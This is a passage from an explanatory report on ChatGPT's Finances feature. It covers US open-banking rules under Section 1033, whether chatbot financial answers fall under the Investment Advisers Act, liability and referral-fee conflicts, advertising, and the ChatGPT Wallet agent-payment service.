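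The survey took place before Finances launched, in a country where it still isn't available, and the question didn't name ChatGPT or describe any safeguards. American bank customers have similar worries. In a survey of almost 2,600 by the consulting firm Deloitte, 72% were concerned about sharing financial information with generative AI tools. But concern doesn't always stop people from using these tools. Among respondents who had used generative AI, 58% had used it to research banking products, which they could do without linking an account.

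## Rules on account access and advice, and OpenAI's commercial interests

Finances depends on data that banks control, and US federal regulators are rewriting the rule on access to that data. Some of the tool's answers also resemble the work of registered investment advisers, but no US regulator or court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot with linked accounts is an investment adviser.

### The rule on sharing bank data

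Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalized a rule to implement that right. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB reopens its open banking rule for comment*, the rule let consumers demand transaction data from card issuers, some payment processors and the institutions that hold their accounts. It also required banks to share the data with companies the customer authorized, without charging those companies for access.

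The rule also barred the companies from using the data beyond what they reasonably needed to provide the service the customer had asked for. Targeted advertising didn't count as part of that service. If the rule applied to Finances, OpenAI would find it hard to justify using someone's card purchases to choose their ads.

Banks sued on the day the CFPB adopted the rule, arguing that the bureau had exceeded its authority. Payments Dive reported that under the Trump administration, the CFPB sided with the banks and asked the court to throw out the rule as "unlawful". The bureau then decided to rewrite the rule instead. In August 2025, the rule was still law but the court had paused the case, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*. That October, the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the bureau worked on a replacement.

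The CFPB had hoped to finish by the end of 2025. Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite* describes reports that the bureau considered skipping public comment because it expected to run out of money. After it received more funding, it reportedly returned to the slower process of taking public comment.

By early August 2026, the CFPB had sent a proposal to the White House for review but hadn't made it public, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). These reviews normally take up to 90 days. The bureau must then publish the proposal and collect comments before writing a final rule, so new requirements are unlikely to apply before 2027. In the meantime, Finances probably relies more on Plaid's agreements with the banks than on any right under Section 1033.

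### Who pays for the connection

Banks say secure data connections are expensive to run and that Section 1033 doesn't stop them from recovering reasonable costs. Fintech companies and consumer groups want access to stay free. Particle.news' *CFPB Weighs Fees as Final Comments Land on Open Banking Rule* reports that Consumer Reports told the CFPB that people shouldn't have to pay to obtain or share their own data. A coalition of crypto, fintech and retail groups warned that fees could cut customers' links to digital wallets.

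The CFPB may let banks charge for data access after a certain number of free requests. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) cites the law firm Ballard Spahr, which reported in June that the bureau was considering this approach.

As an invented example, suppose each bank login came with 50 free requests a month and each further request cost one cent. If Plaid checked a login four times a day, it would make 120 requests in 30 days and owe 70 cents. For someone with three bank logins, the total would be $2.10 a month. A cost of that size would matter for Free users, who pay OpenAI nothing. Checking once a day would avoid the fee, but more answers would be based on yesterday's records.

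In September 2025, without waiting for the new rule, JPMorgan Chase and Plaid announced an agreement under which Plaid pays for access to customer data. OpenAI hasn't said whether it pays any of that cost.

The banks' argument for recovering their costs is reasonable, but many banks also compete with Finances through their own apps, which gives them a reason to charge more than the connection costs. A rule that allows fees would need some way to check them. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expect either banks or fintech companies to sue, whichever way the CFPB decides.

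Some critics object to the sharing itself. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Your bank data are being stolen*, Marchand (2026) argues that forcing banks to share data with companies such as Plaid increases the risk of identity theft. Fees wouldn't reduce that risk unless the money paid for better security.

The CFPB has also reopened the question of who can request data for a consumer. Its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) asks how to interpret the word "representative" in the law. One reading would require the representative to have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the customer's best interest. A budgeting app might not qualify under that reading, and Finances might not either, unless OpenAI accepted duties similar to those of an investment adviser.

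### When advice falls under investment law

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people and companies in the business of advising on securities, such as stocks and bonds, for compensation. Most questions about spending fall outside the Act, but Finances can also read investment accounts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Plaid to Connect Bank Accounts* lists investment risks among the subjects the tool can discuss.

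| Question to ChatGPT | About securities? | Most relevant law |
|---|---|---|
| "How much did I spend on groceries?" | No | General consumer protection law |
| "Which credit card should I get?" | No | Consumer finance law, including its ban on deceptive and abusive practices |
| "How much of my portfolio should be in stocks?" | Probably | Investment Advisers Act |
| "Should I sell my Apple shares?" | Yes | Investment Advisers Act |

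Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, have long interpreted "compensation" to include almost any economic benefit. A monthly ChatGPT subscription could therefore count, even though OpenAI doesn't charge separately for Finances. Whether OpenAI is compensated for advising Free users is less clear, though advertising revenue might count.

An investment adviser generally has to register with the SEC or a state, and it has a fiduciary duty to its clients. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC divided this duty into a duty of care, which includes learning enough about the client to give suitable advice, and a duty of loyalty, which includes disclosing conflicts of interest. For instance, an adviser that earns a commission on a fund has to tell the client before recommending it.

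OpenAI says that ChatGPT "is not a replacement for professional financial advice". This disclaimer sets users' expectations and could help OpenAI argue that they shouldn't have relied on an answer alone. But the Investment Advisers Act defines an adviser by what it does, so a disclaimer can't by itself exempt a company from it. According to the SEC's 2019 interpretation, an adviser and its client can agree to limit the scope of the service, but the client can't waive the fiduciary duty entirely.

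### Whether ChatGPT is an adviser

Supporters of regulation can point to the SEC's treatment of robo-advisers, programs that recommend a portfolio after a customer fills in a questionnaire. In 2017, SEC staff said that robo-advisers have the same fiduciary obligations as other registered advisers, so a program can give regulated advice without a human adviser. Finances may also have far more information about a user than a short questionnaire would collect. It can use their holdings, debts and goals, such as buying a house in five years, to answer a question about whether they should sell a particular stock.

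Supporters could also cite Justice Byron White's separate opinion in *Lowe v. SEC*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about investment newsletters. White wrote that the government can regulate someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and offers judgment based on that client's needs.

OpenAI could also cite the same case. The Act excludes genuine financial publications, and Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, held that the newsletters qualified because they gave everyone the same advice. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is likewise a general source of information, that the user decides what to ask, and that it never manages anyone's investments. It could also make a free speech argument based on a 2018 case about pregnancy clinics, in which Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that speech doesn't lose its constitutional protection just because a professional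 is speaking.

A practical objection to regulation is that OpenAI might make ChatGPT refuse investment questions if the company had to accept an adviser's duties. Most people who can't afford a human adviser would then have less help, and the simulations by Choukhmane and his colleagues suggest that much of the help is good.

None of these judges or officials was writing about ChatGPT, and a court could rule either way. The argument for regulation looks stronger when ChatGPT uses someone's linked portfolio to recommend a trade, because the comparison with a newsletter depends on everyone getting the same advice. The argument is much weaker when ChatGPT helps with a grocery budget or explains what a bond is.

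### What regulators have done since 2025

Federal agencies have mostly withdrawn plans and guidance that might have affected tools like Finances. In June 2025, the SEC dropped a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize certain conflicts of interest in the technology they use to influence investors, for example if an app's algorithm promoted trades that made the firm more money. The proposal would have covered OpenAI only if the company counted as a broker or adviser.

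In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2024 document warning that comparison websites and similar tools could break the law by steering people towards credit cards or loans that paid the operator more. The ban on abusive practices still applies, but companies no longer have the CFPB's explanation of how it covers such recommendations.

FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report in December 2025. In it, FINRA warned brokers about AI agents that act without human approval. The guidance is useful to a brokerage that builds its own assistant, but FINRA doesn't supervise OpenAI.

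### If the advice is wrong

Even if ChatGPT counted as an investment adviser, a user who lost money might recover little. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Advisers Act lets clients cancel a contract and get back what they paid, but not sue for damages. A user who paid $20 a month for a year and lost $10,000 on a bad recommendation could hope to recover $240. The SEC could still bring a case against OpenAI.

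Users might also sue under state law for negligence or misleading advertising. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Courts don't always enforce such caps, but the user would still have to prove that ChatGPT gave the advice and that the advice caused the loss.

It is harder to prove what ChatGPT said in a voice conversation, because OpenAI normally deletes the recording after 30 days and the transcript isn't verbatim. Someone who asks aloud about a stock sale in November and discovers a mistake when they file their taxes in April may have no exact record of the answer. For an important decision, users could ask the same question in text and save the reply.

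### From an answer to an application

OpenAI wants users to be able to act on ChatGPT's answers through Intuit. In the planned service, someone who gets a credit card recommendation could see their chance of approval and apply without leaving ChatGPT. Someone who asks about selling a stock could get a tax estimate and book a session with a local tax expert. Zach Perret, Plaid's chief executive, also expects Finances to expand. He told Bloomberg that "what we launch with is not what we'll end with," as Quartz reported.

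OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it would earn a fee when a user applies for a card or books an expert. Intuit already pays OpenAI for its models, under a contract announced in November 2025 and worth more than $100 million. Intuit also owns Credit Karma, which earns money when members take out cards and loans it shows them. Intuit could therefore profit from a recommendation even if OpenAI received no referral fee.

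A referral fee can change which of two good products a company recommends first, though it doesn't make the recommendation bad. Suppose a user wants to move a $4,000 debt to a card that charges no interest for a year. One such card has a 3% transfer fee ($120) and another has a 5% fee ($200). If only the second card's issuer pays for referrals, the company earns more when the user picks the card that costs them $80 more.

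Sponsored recommendations would be harder to notice by ear. A comparison website can show ten cards in a table and label the sponsored ones. A spoken answer may mention only one or two, and a user who interrupts could miss a disclosure at the end. OpenAI could address this by having ChatGPT disclose any payment before it names the product.

### Advertising

When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said they wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers. It also said it wouldn't show ads near sensitive or regulated subjects such as health, mental health and politics, but it didn't mention personal finance. OpenAI planned to test the ads on its Free and Go plans, which have included Finances since October.

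OpenAI has a strong incentive to earn money from people who don't subscribe. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of the third quarter of 2026 and 1.2 billion weekly users, a ratio of roughly one in twelve, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Financial companies would presumably pay well to reach someone who has just asked about credit card debt. A clear rule against using linked account data to select ads would cost OpenAI some of that revenue but make Finances easier to trust.

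### Wallet

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced on 13 November 2026, lets an AI agent buy things for the user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says the wallet will initially work through "dots", the company's personal agents, for Pro subscribers in the United States. Subscribers must be at least 18 and have an eligible American Express, Mastercard or Visa card.

The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, they review the items, total and card, then approve with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then supplies a token with its own number, expiration date and security code to stand in for the real card. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real number, and that the card keeps its usual rewards and dispute protections.

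Wallet doesn't let Finances spend money. Finances still only reads accounts, while Wallet charges a card through its payment network. If the user has linked that card to Finances, the purchase should later appear among their transactions there. OpenAI hasn't described any direct exchange of data between the two tools.

People could still use them together, for example by asking Finances aloud whether they can afford a $90 jacket and then telling their dot to buy it. They would have to pass the security check, though OpenAI expects this to loosen over time. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), users may eventually approve a spending limit, category or period in advance and leave individual purchases to the agent. An error in Finances could then cost users more, because an agent might spend money based on a wrong total before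 the user noticed.

OpenAI takes no share of purchases for now, according to *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026), which relies on CNBC's reporting. If OpenAI started taking a share, it would earn money from users' shopping while advising them on how to shop less. The sample savings plan would cut a user's shopping from about $388 to $300 a month. At a hypothetical 2% commission, and if all the shopping went through Wallet, that cut would cost OpenAI $1.76 a month. A single $100 credit card referral fee would equal almost five years of that lost commission, so card recommendations would create the larger conflict of interest.

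Wallet also needs shops to cooperate. OpenAI warns that some websites may block its agents by accident and that fraud systems may reject legitimate purchases. Steele (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers also ban AI agents. OpenAI launched a shopping feature called Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 but soon retreated to helping people find and compare products. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on monetization and payments, described Wallet as the next step after that.

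Banks are cautious about giving AI agents access to customer accounts. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the bank wouldn't let outside AI agents move money or pay bills from customer accounts. Wallet avoids part of this problem by paying by card. OpenAI would probably need a bank's agreement for Finances to pay a bill from a checking account.

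### Assistants from banks

Some banks offered voice assistants long before Finances did. Bank of America introduced Erica in 2018, and by August 2025 customers had used it more than three billion times. They can speak or type to it, and it can help them pay bills and transfer money, which Finances can't do. Erica works mainly with Bank of America's own accounts, so it is less useful for someone whose cards, savings and loans are spread across several banks.

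Wells Fargo's assistant, Fargo, handled about 245 million interactions in 2024. Chintan Mehta, the bank's chief information officer, said in 2025 that Fargo transcribes speech on the customer's phone and removes sensitive details before a Google model identifies what the customer wants. The bank's systems then look up the account. This gives Google much less information than Finances gives OpenAI, but Google's model also can't use the customer's finances to reason about a difficult question.
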